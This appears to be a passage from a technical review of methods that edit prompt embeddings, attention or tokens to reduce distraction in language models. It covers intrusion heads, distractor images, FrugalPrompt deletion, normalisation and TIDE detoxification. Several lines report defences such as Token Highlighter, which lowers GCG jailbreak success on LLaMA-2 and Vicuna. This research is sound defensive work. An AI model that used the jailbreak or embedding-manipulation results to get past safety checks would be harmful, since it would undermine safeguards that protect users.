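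Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At N = 2, they answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, but to only 4% of other non-matching letters. This may be because attention isn't precise enough to separate neighbouring letters, or because it reaches the right letter but information from other letters interferes with the decision.

When a model missed a true match, its five most important heads usually attended to the right place. They gave more attention to a neighbouring line than to the target's line in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. This test is fairly lenient because it compares the target's line only with its two neighbours, not with every other line. Still, the results are good evidence that many misses have a cause other than attention to a neighbour.

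On 91% to 96% of lure errors, by contrast, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target. The model's internal vectors still contained the information needed to reject the lure. A simple classifier trained on those vectors correctly labelled 95% of these errors as lures at N = 2 and 86% at N = 3.

Gong then changed the models and measured their sensitivity, $d'$, which is the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. A model performing at chance has a $d'$ of 0. The unmodified models had a median $d'$ of 2.57 at N = 1 and 0.91 at N = 4.

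| Change to the model, N = 2 to 4 | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter information from all earlier items except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of those vectors of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |

Removing letter information from the other items helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 1.60 to 3.38 at N = 3. The models made fewer false alarms and detected almost as many true matches as before.

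Gong concludes that the problem lies in using the retrieved item, not in finding it. The results for misses support this, but the comparison between interventions is less decisive. Sharpening divides the attention scores by 0.67, which widens the gap between the target and the lure, whichever has more weight. If one has twice the other's weight, it ends up with 2.8 times as much. Since the lure usually has more attention when it causes an error, sharpening could make these errors worse. Masking attention to the lures would have tested more directly whether less attention to them helps.

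Removing letter information probably changes attention too, because the edit applies at every layer and heads compute their keys from the edited vectors. After the edit, a head that matches on "r" should give an earlier "r" a lower attention score. Some of the benefit may therefore come from lower attention to the lure, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of weaker content.

This intervention resembles soft removal more than any other in the section's experiments. The nearest embedding edit would move each distracting letter halfway towards the average embedding of all the letters, leaving its position unchanged. Halving the embedding would do less, because normalisation in the first layer largely undoes it. The edit towards the average would still apply only once, whereas Gong's intervention removes letter information again at each layer. It also requires knowing which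 letter is the target.

The misses also make it harder to interpret the rise in attention to facts after gradient subtraction, because a model can attend to the right text and still answer wrongly.

### How an irrelevant sentence weakens the correct answer

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta et al., 2026) examines text that is unrelated to the question and contains no competing answer. Putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. The added sentence makes words such as "Computers" more probable, but this alone doesn't explain why the logit of "Berlin" falls.

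They looked for what they call intrusion heads, which attend to the irrelevant text and contribute less to the correct answer when it is present. Each head's output is a sum over tokens, so they split it into a part $P$ from the irrelevant text and a part $U$ from everything else. The irrelevant text promoted words related to itself but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer. The loss came from $U$, where the question's own words contributed less than they did without the irrelevant text.

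An invented example shows one way that less attention to distractors can give better answers. Suppose a head gives "Germany" half of its attention, and each unit of attention to "Germany" adds 2 to the logit of "Berlin", so the head adds 1.0. If an irrelevant sentence then takes 40% of the head's attention and shrinks every other weight by the same proportion, the weight of "Germany" falls to 0.3 and the contribution to 0.6. Masking the sentence multiplies the remaining weights by $1/(1-0.4)$ and brings the contribution back to 1.0.

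In this example, lowering attention to the distractor fixes the whole problem. Real models seem more complicated. When Kukreja and colleagues masked attention from the last position to the added text in every head in the middle third of the layers, the correct answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a run without the added text recovered 41% to 90% of the loss in four of the five models. For Llama-3.1-8B with short prefixes, it recovered 61% of a loss of 1.45, or nearly 0.9. The heads' outputs had therefore changed for reasons other than their direct attention to the added text. Earlier layers, or other positions in the question, may already have taken in some of its information.

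The fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, was an exception. Short irrelevant prefixes raised its logit for the correct answer by about 0.5, and with long ones the replacement had no clear benefit. The replacement also removes much of the benefit of a prefix that contains the answer.

Kukreja and colleagues got better results with a narrower mask. They blocked attention from the last position to the context in about ten intrusion heads per model, excluding heads that retrieve useful evidence. On four tasks covering mathematics, Wikipedia questions and medical abstracts, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. Masking the top 20 heads, including some that also retrieve evidence, recovered only 31%. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position with a copy from a run without distractors recovered 98%, but that run already gives the better answer.

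Lowering attention to distractors in the right heads corrects answers in this setting. These heads are mostly, if not entirely, different from the ones that cause entrainment. None of the 20 heads with the highest intrusion scores was in the entrainment set used for comparison. An edit could therefore make a distractor word less probable and still leave the correct answer with less support than before.

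Kukreja and colleagues also compared the irrelevant text with matched filler text. The irrelevant text still made distractor words more likely than filler did, but the difference in support for the correct answer was much smaller, which suggests that filler also reduces that support. Replacing a distractor's embedding with a neutral vector would then stop the unwanted words from gaining probability. Unlike hard removal, though, it would leave tokens that can take attention from the question.

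### Counting the answers that an intervention breaks

The share of lost accuracy that an intervention recovers is a net figure. An intervention that corrects 100 answers and spoils 60 gets the same score as one that corrects 40 and spoils none. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports corrected and spoiled answers separately for questions about images.

Adding five irrelevant images to questions that one image answers lowered average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points across three vision-language models and five benchmarks. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points that Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost. The model could usually pick the relevant image when asked, so choosing the wrong one can't explain most of its errors.

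Huynh and colleagues then blocked different attention connections in layers 9 to 17 of this model. They counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer under every rotation of the answer options. With five distractors, 2,323 questions had gone from right to wrong, and 4,118 had stayed right. The net change in the table is an estimate from the rounded percentages.

| Connection blocked | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Net change |
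|---|---|---|---|
| From distractor images to everything after them | 56% | 5% | about +1,100 |
| From distractor images to all text | 47% | 5% | about +890 |
| From all earlier tokens to each image | 10% | 57% | about −2,100 |
| From distractor images to the final position only | 3% | 2% | about 0 |

In the bottom row, blocking the connection to the final position repaired only 3% of the answers, which helps to rule out the possibility that any small disturbance could repair them by chance. The row also shows that the final position's attention can be misleading. Only 3.6% of that attention went to images without distractors, and 5.1% to images with them. The harmful information first entered the text of the question and reached the final position from there.

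Blocking attention between images works better than the third row suggests when a model is trained with it, as its inventors intended. Huynh and colleagues trained a model with a version of it in later layers, and accuracy with distractors averaged 67.0%, compared with 59.3% for the original model.

The best results came from a training method that penalises the model when distractors change its answer probabilities. The method doesn't control attention. With five distractors, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 67.0%, while training on the same images without the penalty gave 64.1%. Both versions moved attention from the distractors to the relevant image, mostly in the middle layers. This shift may explain some of the gain from training, but its presence doesn't explain the extra 2.9 points from the penalty, because it appeared in both versions.

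To work here, an embedding edit would have to stop the distractors' content from reaching the question's tokens, a transfer that happens mainly in the middle layers. Replacing the distractors with black images of the same size gives an idea of what neutral embeddings could achieve. Across the three models, accuracy fell by 3.2 points with five black images, compared with 13.3 with real ones. Neutral replacement might therefore avoid about three quarters of the loss, if a score could identify which images to replace. Deleting the other images after the model had correctly chosen the relevant one fully restored its accuracy.

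## Why an edit that works on one task or model can fail on another

Few experiments keep the edit the same and change only the task or only the model, but they have found some large failures. Other failures are predictable from how particular models process embeddings, but still need measuring.

### Failures that experiments have found

Vicuna-7B-V1.5 is Llama 2 with further training, so it has the same architecture as LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, but Token Highlighter needs a different shrink factor for each. When Hu and colleagues halved the embeddings of the highest-scoring quarter of tokens, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 50% to 1% on LLaMA-2 but only from 87% to 66% on Vicuna. The difference probably comes from the extra training, though the two models may also have faced different attack strings.

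Changing the task can matter even more. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) shortens prompts by deleting the tokens with the lowest attribution scores. In its example, a review saying that the movie was good and that the writer liked it very much becomes "movie good liked much". BERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters, is used to score the tokens, and a much larger model then receives the shortened text. The scores are computed with either GlobEnc, which combines attention weights with the lengths of the vectors they act on, or DecompX, which also follows each token's contribution through the feedforward networks. Neither method uses gradients, so the results concern deleting tokens by attribution score in general.

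The table shows Llama-3 8B's results with GlobEnc, in percent. The summary scores are ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a reference summary.

| Tokens kept | Sentiment | Summaries | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.9 | 23.2 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
| 80% | 94.2 | 22.6 | 79.8 | 50.0 |
| 60% | 94.2 | 22.0 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| 50% | 92.1 | 21.3 | 71.6 | 14.6 |

Deleting half the tokens lowers the score by less than three points on sentiment but by 64 points on mathematics, so testing this method only on sentiment would have made it look almost harmless.

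The best way to score tokens also depends on the task. Raiyan and colleagues compared keeping the highest-scoring tokens, random tokens, and the lowest-scoring tokens. These are the results for OpenAI's o3-mini with half the tokens kept.

| Tokens kept | Sentiment | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Highest half by GlobEnc | 93.2 | 33.2 |
| Random half, GlobEnc run | 88.6 | 5.8 |
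| Lowest half by GlobEnc | 62.6 | 1.4 |
| Highest half by DecompX | 64.1 | 53.3 |
| Random half, DecompX run | 89.3 | 1.1 |
| Lowest half by DecompX | 69.6 | 1.4 |

DecompX is the better choice for mathematics. On sentiment, however, keeping the half of the tokens it scored highest gave worse results than keeping a random half, or even the lowest-scoring half. The same was true when the prompts kept 60% or 80% of their tokens. So with the same model, choosing tokens by score can work on one task and be worse than choosing at random on another.

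Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the test questions in training, because the models often answered correctly from the lowest-scoring tokens. They acknowledge that leftover clues and general knowledge could also explain this. If the models remembered answers, the sentiment and question-answering results overstate how much meaning survives the deletions.

The effect of an edit also depends on the model that receives the text. GlobEnc's scores come from BERT, so every model gets the same shortened text. Removing half the tokens lowered Llama-3 8B's ROUGE-1 score by 8% and GPT-3.5's by 40%.

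### Answers that depend on several tokens

The edit probably reduces accuracy more on mathematics problems because each one needs several particular tokens. If a correct answer needs all of $k$ tokens, and each survives the edit independently with probability $r$, the chance that they all survive is $r^k$. With $k = 4$, that chance is 41% when $r = 0.8$, 13% when $r = 0.6$ and 6% when $r = 0.5$.

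This simple model fits most of the random-deletion results well. Multiplying those chances by o3-mini's accuracy on full prompts predicts accuracies of 39%, 12% and 6% at the 80%, 60% and 50% levels. The measured accuracies in the GlobEnc run were 37%, 10% and 6%. Those in the DecompX run were similar at 80% and 60%, but only 1% at 50%. In sentiment classification, losing one opinion word rarely matters because a review usually expresses its opinion several times.

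Raiyan and colleagues describe the same problem with an upper bound. If an edit deletes a set $D$ of $q$ tokens with scores $s_i$, then under their assumptions

$$\text{rise in loss} \le C\sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,q(q-1)$$

The constant $C$ links a token's score to the harm from deleting it alone, and $\gamma$ limits the extra harm from deleting two tokens together. A good ranking keeps the $C$ term of the bound small, but for a given $\gamma$, the other term depends only on the number of deletions. Ten deleted tokens form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. A task where tokens depend heavily on one another has a large $\gamma$, so the bound allows much more damage.

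The bound doesn't prove that such damage will occur. It also assumes that BERT's scores reflect how much deletions harm a much larger model, which Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge they did not check. DecompX's results on sentiment are a reason to doubt that assumption.

A model can still solve math problems accurately after some tokens are deleted. LLMLingua-2, a compressor trained on GPT-4's choices of what to cut, kept o3-mini's accuracy at 92% with 80% of the tokens, compared with 85% for DecompX and 72% for GlobEnc.

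An edit can also do more harm on long answers, because small errors accumulate. Suppose an edit lowers the chance of getting each step of a solution right from 98% to 95%. The chance of getting every step of a ten-step solution right then falls from 82% to 60%.

A distractor can also return during generation. An embedding edit changes the embeddings of tokens in the prompt but not those of tokens the model writes. In the apple problem, if the model copies Tom's age into its working, the new "12" has an unedited embedding, and later steps can attend to it. Fixing this would require scoring and editing the model's output as it grows, which would take many more backward passes.

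### What shrinking does in a model with normalisation

Some failures should follow from a model's architecture. The results in this part are derivations from the models' designs, not experimental findings.

Llama models normalise a copy of the residual stream before each sublayer, meaning a set of attention heads or a feedforward network. They use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the typical size of its numbers:

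$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{m + \epsilon}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which doesn't affect the argument. For an embedding shrunk by a factor $\beta$,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(\beta x) = \frac{\beta x}{\sqrt{\beta^2 m + \epsilon}} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{m + \epsilon/\beta^2}}$$

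Shrinking the embedding therefore has the same effect as increasing $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/\beta^2$. If $\epsilon/\beta^2$ is still tiny compared with $m$, the first layer computes almost the same queries, keys and values as before.

The edit then takes effect through the residual stream. Suppose $x = (3, 4)$, $\beta = 0.5$, and the first sublayer adds $(1, -1)$. The sublayer adds the same vector to $x$ and $\beta x$ because it receives the same normalised input for both.

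| | Original | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 4) | (1.5, 2) |
| Normalised input to the first sublayer | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| First sublayer's output | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Residual stream afterwards | (4, 3) | (2.5, 1) |
| Normalised input to the second sublayer | (1.13, 0.85) | (1.31, 0.53) |

The sublayer's output turns the original vector by 16 degrees and the shrunk one by 31. In general, if $o$ is a sublayer's output,

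$$\beta x + o = \beta\left(x + \frac{o}{\beta}\right)$$

The next normalisation removes the factor outside the brackets. The same applies at every later layer, so shrinking an embedding has the same effect as keeping it at full size and multiplying every sublayer's output at that position by $1/\beta$, which is about 3.3 when $\beta = 0.3$.

The edit falls short of removing a word, because the first layer's heads still attend to the word and pass on its value vector at nearly full strength, and the feedforward network at its position still adds information about it. How much the edit changes later layers depends on the size of the embedding relative to the vectors that the sublayers add. That ratio can vary between models, and even between words in the same model, so there is little reason to expect one value of $\beta$ to suit them all.

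The constant $\epsilon$ matters when the embedding's values are small. Llama 3.1 uses 0.00001. For that value, the next table shows the length of the normalised vector after shrinking, as a fraction of its original length.

| Typical size of the embedding's numbers, $\sqrt{m}$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
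| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

A size of 0.02 is realistic, since models often start training with embeddings at about that scale. Strongly shrinking such embeddings does weaken the first layer's input. Two models with the same architecture can therefore respond differently to the same $\beta$ if one has larger embeddings.

### Models that handle embeddings differently

Models differ in how they process an embedding before the first layer. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, and BERT adds a position vector and then normalises the sum. In both, halving only the token embedding increases the influence of position relative to the word. Llama instead applies position information inside the attention heads, so halving the embedding has little effect on the first layer.

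ModernBERT, a newer encoder, normalises each token embedding before doing anything else, and no unnormalised copy enters the residual stream. Shrinking an embedding by a factor $\beta$ therefore has almost no effect at any layer until $\beta$ is close enough to zero for the normalisation's $\epsilon$ to matter. Replacing the embedding with the zero vector removes the word's content completely. Soft removal would thus leave a word's content almost intact over most of the range of $\beta$, then remove it abruptly near zero.

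Gradient times input also fails in such a model, because it is zero whenever rescaling an embedding leaves the output unchanged. GIM's treatment of normalisation addresses this problem. In ModernBERT the problem affects the whole score, so every token, including the critical ones, gets a score near zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline can still give a useful score, but almost all of the change in the output happens near the start of the path, so an average over a few evenly spaced points could miss much of it.

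If rescaling a token's embedding $x$ doesn't change the output $f$, so that $f(\beta x) = f(x)$, ranking tokens by gradient norm would partly rank them by embedding length. This is because the gradient at $\beta x$ is $1/\beta$ times the gradient at $x$. If two tokens' embeddings point the same way but one is half as long, the two tokens would have the same effect on the output in the same position, but the shorter one would have twice the gradient norm.

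This affects Llama models less, because their gradients also pass through the unnormalised residual stream. Another weakness of Tang and colleagues' derivation for replacing the IG score with the gradient norm is that it leaves out normalisation.

### Small moves that change the output but not the words

Gradient subtraction avoids the problem of scale because it can change an embedding's direction. But even when an edit produces the desired output, we may learn little about the words it changed.

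Informal experiments with ModernBERT-large illustrate this. An optimiser adjusted the embeddings of the prompt "The animal that says bark is a", followed by a blank. The target was the model's own probabilities for the same prompt with "neigh" in place of "bark", which made "horse" the likely answer. The optimiser soon matched the target almost exactly.

After 500 steps, the embedding of "bark" had moved by only 0.8, while the distance from "bark" to "neigh" is about 2.5. It had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other word, but the cosine similarity between its movement and that direction was only about 0.3, so it was still about 2.4 from "neigh". Even after 10,000 steps, the nearest word was still "bark". This example was unusually neat among the 64.

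The gradients were almost perpendicular to the original embeddings, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The normalisation argument predicts this for ModernBERT, but the result is weak confirmation because two random vectors with 1,024 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

Another run started from random vectors instead of words. The optimiser again reached the target with small changes to the vectors, so it could produce the chosen output from a meaningless prompt. This fits the method, since subtracting the gradient lowers the loss by construction. A ten-token prompt gives the optimiser 10,240 numbers to adjust, so there are probably many nearby solutions, few of which need to be meaningful.

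Llama-3.2-1B also reached a "horse" target from random vectors, in fewer than 1,000 steps and with small moves. But some of its vectors ended up nearest to a different word, which didn't happen in ModernBERT, and the new words were nonsense. The reason is unclear. A random vector may be about equally far from many words, so a slight move could change which is nearest, but that would apply to ModernBERT too. The Llama code also penalized large embeddings, so the model may not have been the only difference.

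### Detoxifying a prompt without changing its text

The same effect appears in a method meant for practical use. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, edited prompt embeddings to make a model's continuations less toxic. Their method, TIDE, estimates a gradient from outputs alone. It adds random noise to the embeddings $X$, generates a continuation for each noisy version, and asks a toxicity classifier for a score $\Phi$ between 0 and 1. With $N$ noise samples $U_i$ and a noise size of $\mu$, the estimate is

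$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

If a noisy version has a toxicity of 0.9 and the original has 0.7, the estimate points partly in the direction of that noise, and subtracting the estimate moves the embeddings the other way. TIDE scales the estimate to length 1, takes a step, and limits how far the embeddings can turn from their original directions. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5 or it has done ten rounds.

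On GPT-2 Large, TIDE reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of three from 63.9% to 0.3%. Perplexity, measured with a larger model to check fluency, rose from 4.1 to 5.5. At the same perplexity, the share was 12.0% with RAD, which uses a trained reward model to guide each word choice. TIDE also balanced toxicity and fluency well on Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B.

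The near-zero rate is partly a result of the evaluation setup, because TIDE keeps trying until its output passes the same classifier used in the evaluation. To address this, Saglam and Kalogerias evaluated the results with a second classifier, and TIDE still did better at similar perplexity.

Every edited embedding remained closest to its original word, so converting the edited prompt back to text gives the original prompt and loses the benefit. Copying the text to another model therefore doesn't transfer the improvement. The edited embeddings don't carry over either, because each model has its own embedding space.

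Saglam and Kalogerias describe the direction of each step as near-optimal under standard assumptions. That is hard to accept for Llama 3.1-8B, where they estimated the gradient from only $N = 16$ samples. A 20-token prompt has 81,920 embedding coordinates. For a smooth function, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient would be about $\sqrt{16/81{,}920} = 0.014$, so the step would be almost perpendicular to the best direction. They suggest that detoxification doesn't need an exact direction, which seems right. It may be an easy target, because a continuation can avoid toxicity in many ways. The main comparison has no baseline that moves the embeddings at random and keeps the least toxic result, so it is unclear how much the gradient estimate itself helps.

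A factual question has far fewer acceptable answers than a prompt has non-toxic continuations. A toxicity classifier can score any continuation without a reference answer, but checking a factual answer usually requires one. Programming is somewhere in between, because tests can check a program without a reference solution. But most tiny changes to an embedding would leave the number of passed tests the same, and the estimated gradient would then be zero.

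TIDE's main results also depend on a low temperature, which makes the generated text less random. At 0.1, the model gives nearly the same continuation each time, so differences in toxicity mostly reflect the noise in the embeddings. At higher temperatures, the method needs several continuations for each noisy version. SASA, a rival method that adjusts word probabilities during generation, works poorly at low temperatures. At 0.1, the model was already so sure of its next word that the adjustments rarely changed it, and 62% of GPT-2's prompts still led to a toxic continuation, barely fewer than with no defence.

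### Settings that do not carry over

The same step size can change embeddings by very different amounts in different models. Gemma 2-2B multiplies each token embedding $x$ by 48, the square root of its 2,304 dimensions, before the first layer. Suppose that an otherwise identical model stores the multiplied embedding, $y = 48x$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is 48 times the gradient with respect to $y$. Subtracting $\eta$ times the gradient from $x$ therefore moves $y$ by $48^2 = 2{,}304$ times as much as subtracting $\eta$ times the gradient from $y$ directly. A step size that works in the second model could be destructive in Gemma, even though both models compute the same function.

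Scaling the gradient to length 1, as TIDE does, reduces this factor to 48. Making the step a fixed fraction of the embedding's length would remove it. Tang and colleagues do neither, so their step size of 0.00005 can have a different effect on models they didn't tune it on. Even within one model, the size of the gradient depends on how confident the prediction is and on whether the loss is summed or averaged over the output tokens.

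Rules for selecting tokens can also fail on a new task or model. Token Highlighter edits a quarter of the tokens in every query. Even if the scores identified a ten-token distractor perfectly, this rule would edit 240 other tokens in a 1,000-token prompt. In a 20-token prompt with the same distractor, it would edit only five tokens, leaving half of the distractor unchanged. With a score cut-off, the number of edits can vary with the number of distractor tokens, but gradient scores have no common scale across models, so each model needs its own cut-off.

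With TIDE, toxicity doesn't consistently fall or rise as the noise size or the number of samples increases, so it isn't clear which way to adjust those settings. The limit on turning has a more predictable effect, with a stricter limit making the text more fluent but more toxic.

Tuning an edit on several tasks at once might help, as searching several factual relations together did for the attention heads behind entrainment.

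### Where each method has been tested

The table covers the methods that change a model's input, either in use or during training. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Method | Tasks | Models | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient subtraction without training | Tracking planted facts | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gradients and the correct answer |
| Context Denoising Training | Long documents, code, planted facts | Llama 3 and 3.1 (8B), Qwen2.5 (7B), Qwen3 (8B), Mistral (7B) | Gradients and correct outputs during training |
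| LeaF | Mathematics, programming | Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B) | Student's and teacher's gradients and correct answers during training |
| Token Highlighter | Jailbreaks, ordinary instructions | Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 (7B), Llama 3 and 3.1 (8B), Gemma 2 (9B) | Gradients for every query |
| Gradient Token Masking | Attacks hidden in images, questions about images | Qwen2-VL (7B), Phi-3-Vision, LLaVA-1.5 | Gradients for every query |
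| TIDE | Toxic continuations | GPT-2 Large (0.8B), Gemma 2 (2B), Qwen3 (4B), Llama 3.1 (8B) | Access to input embeddings and a toxicity classifier |
| FrugalPrompt | Sentiment, summaries, question answering, mathematics | Llama 3 (8B and 70B), GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o3-mini | Only the text, plus scores from BERT |

None of the language models in the embedding-edit rows has more than 9 billion parameters. Much larger models might respond differently to the same edits.

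Context Denoising Training has the best evidence of working across model families. On LongBench-E, it raised the average score by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5, 2.3 for Qwen3 and 3.5 for Mistral. On HELMET, another set of long-context tests, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46.5 to 49.7, with gains in all seven categories. These results support the whole procedure, but without ordinary training as a control, they don't isolate the effect of the embedding edit. Training also lets a model's weights adapt to the edit, which can't happen when the edit is made only at inference.

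People who use a closed model through its provider's interface generally can't compute gradients, because the interface returns text without exposing the weights. TIDE needs no gradients, and Saglam and Kalogerias present it as suitable for black-box models. But it has to submit edited embeddings, and ordinary interfaces accept only inputs such as text and images.

The remaining option for a closed model is deletion guided by another model, as in FrugalPrompt. A user could compute gradient scores on an open model, delete the low-scoring text and send the rest to the closed one. The scores would then measure what influences the open model, which may differ from what influences the closed one. FrugalPrompt's encoder also processes at most 512 tokens at a time. It scores the sentences of longer texts one by one, so the scores can't reflect that a sentence that seems unimportant on its own is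 essential to understanding text on another page. A user with a sample of questions and known answers can test the deletions on the closed model, comparing the results with those from the full prompt and from random deletions of the same length.
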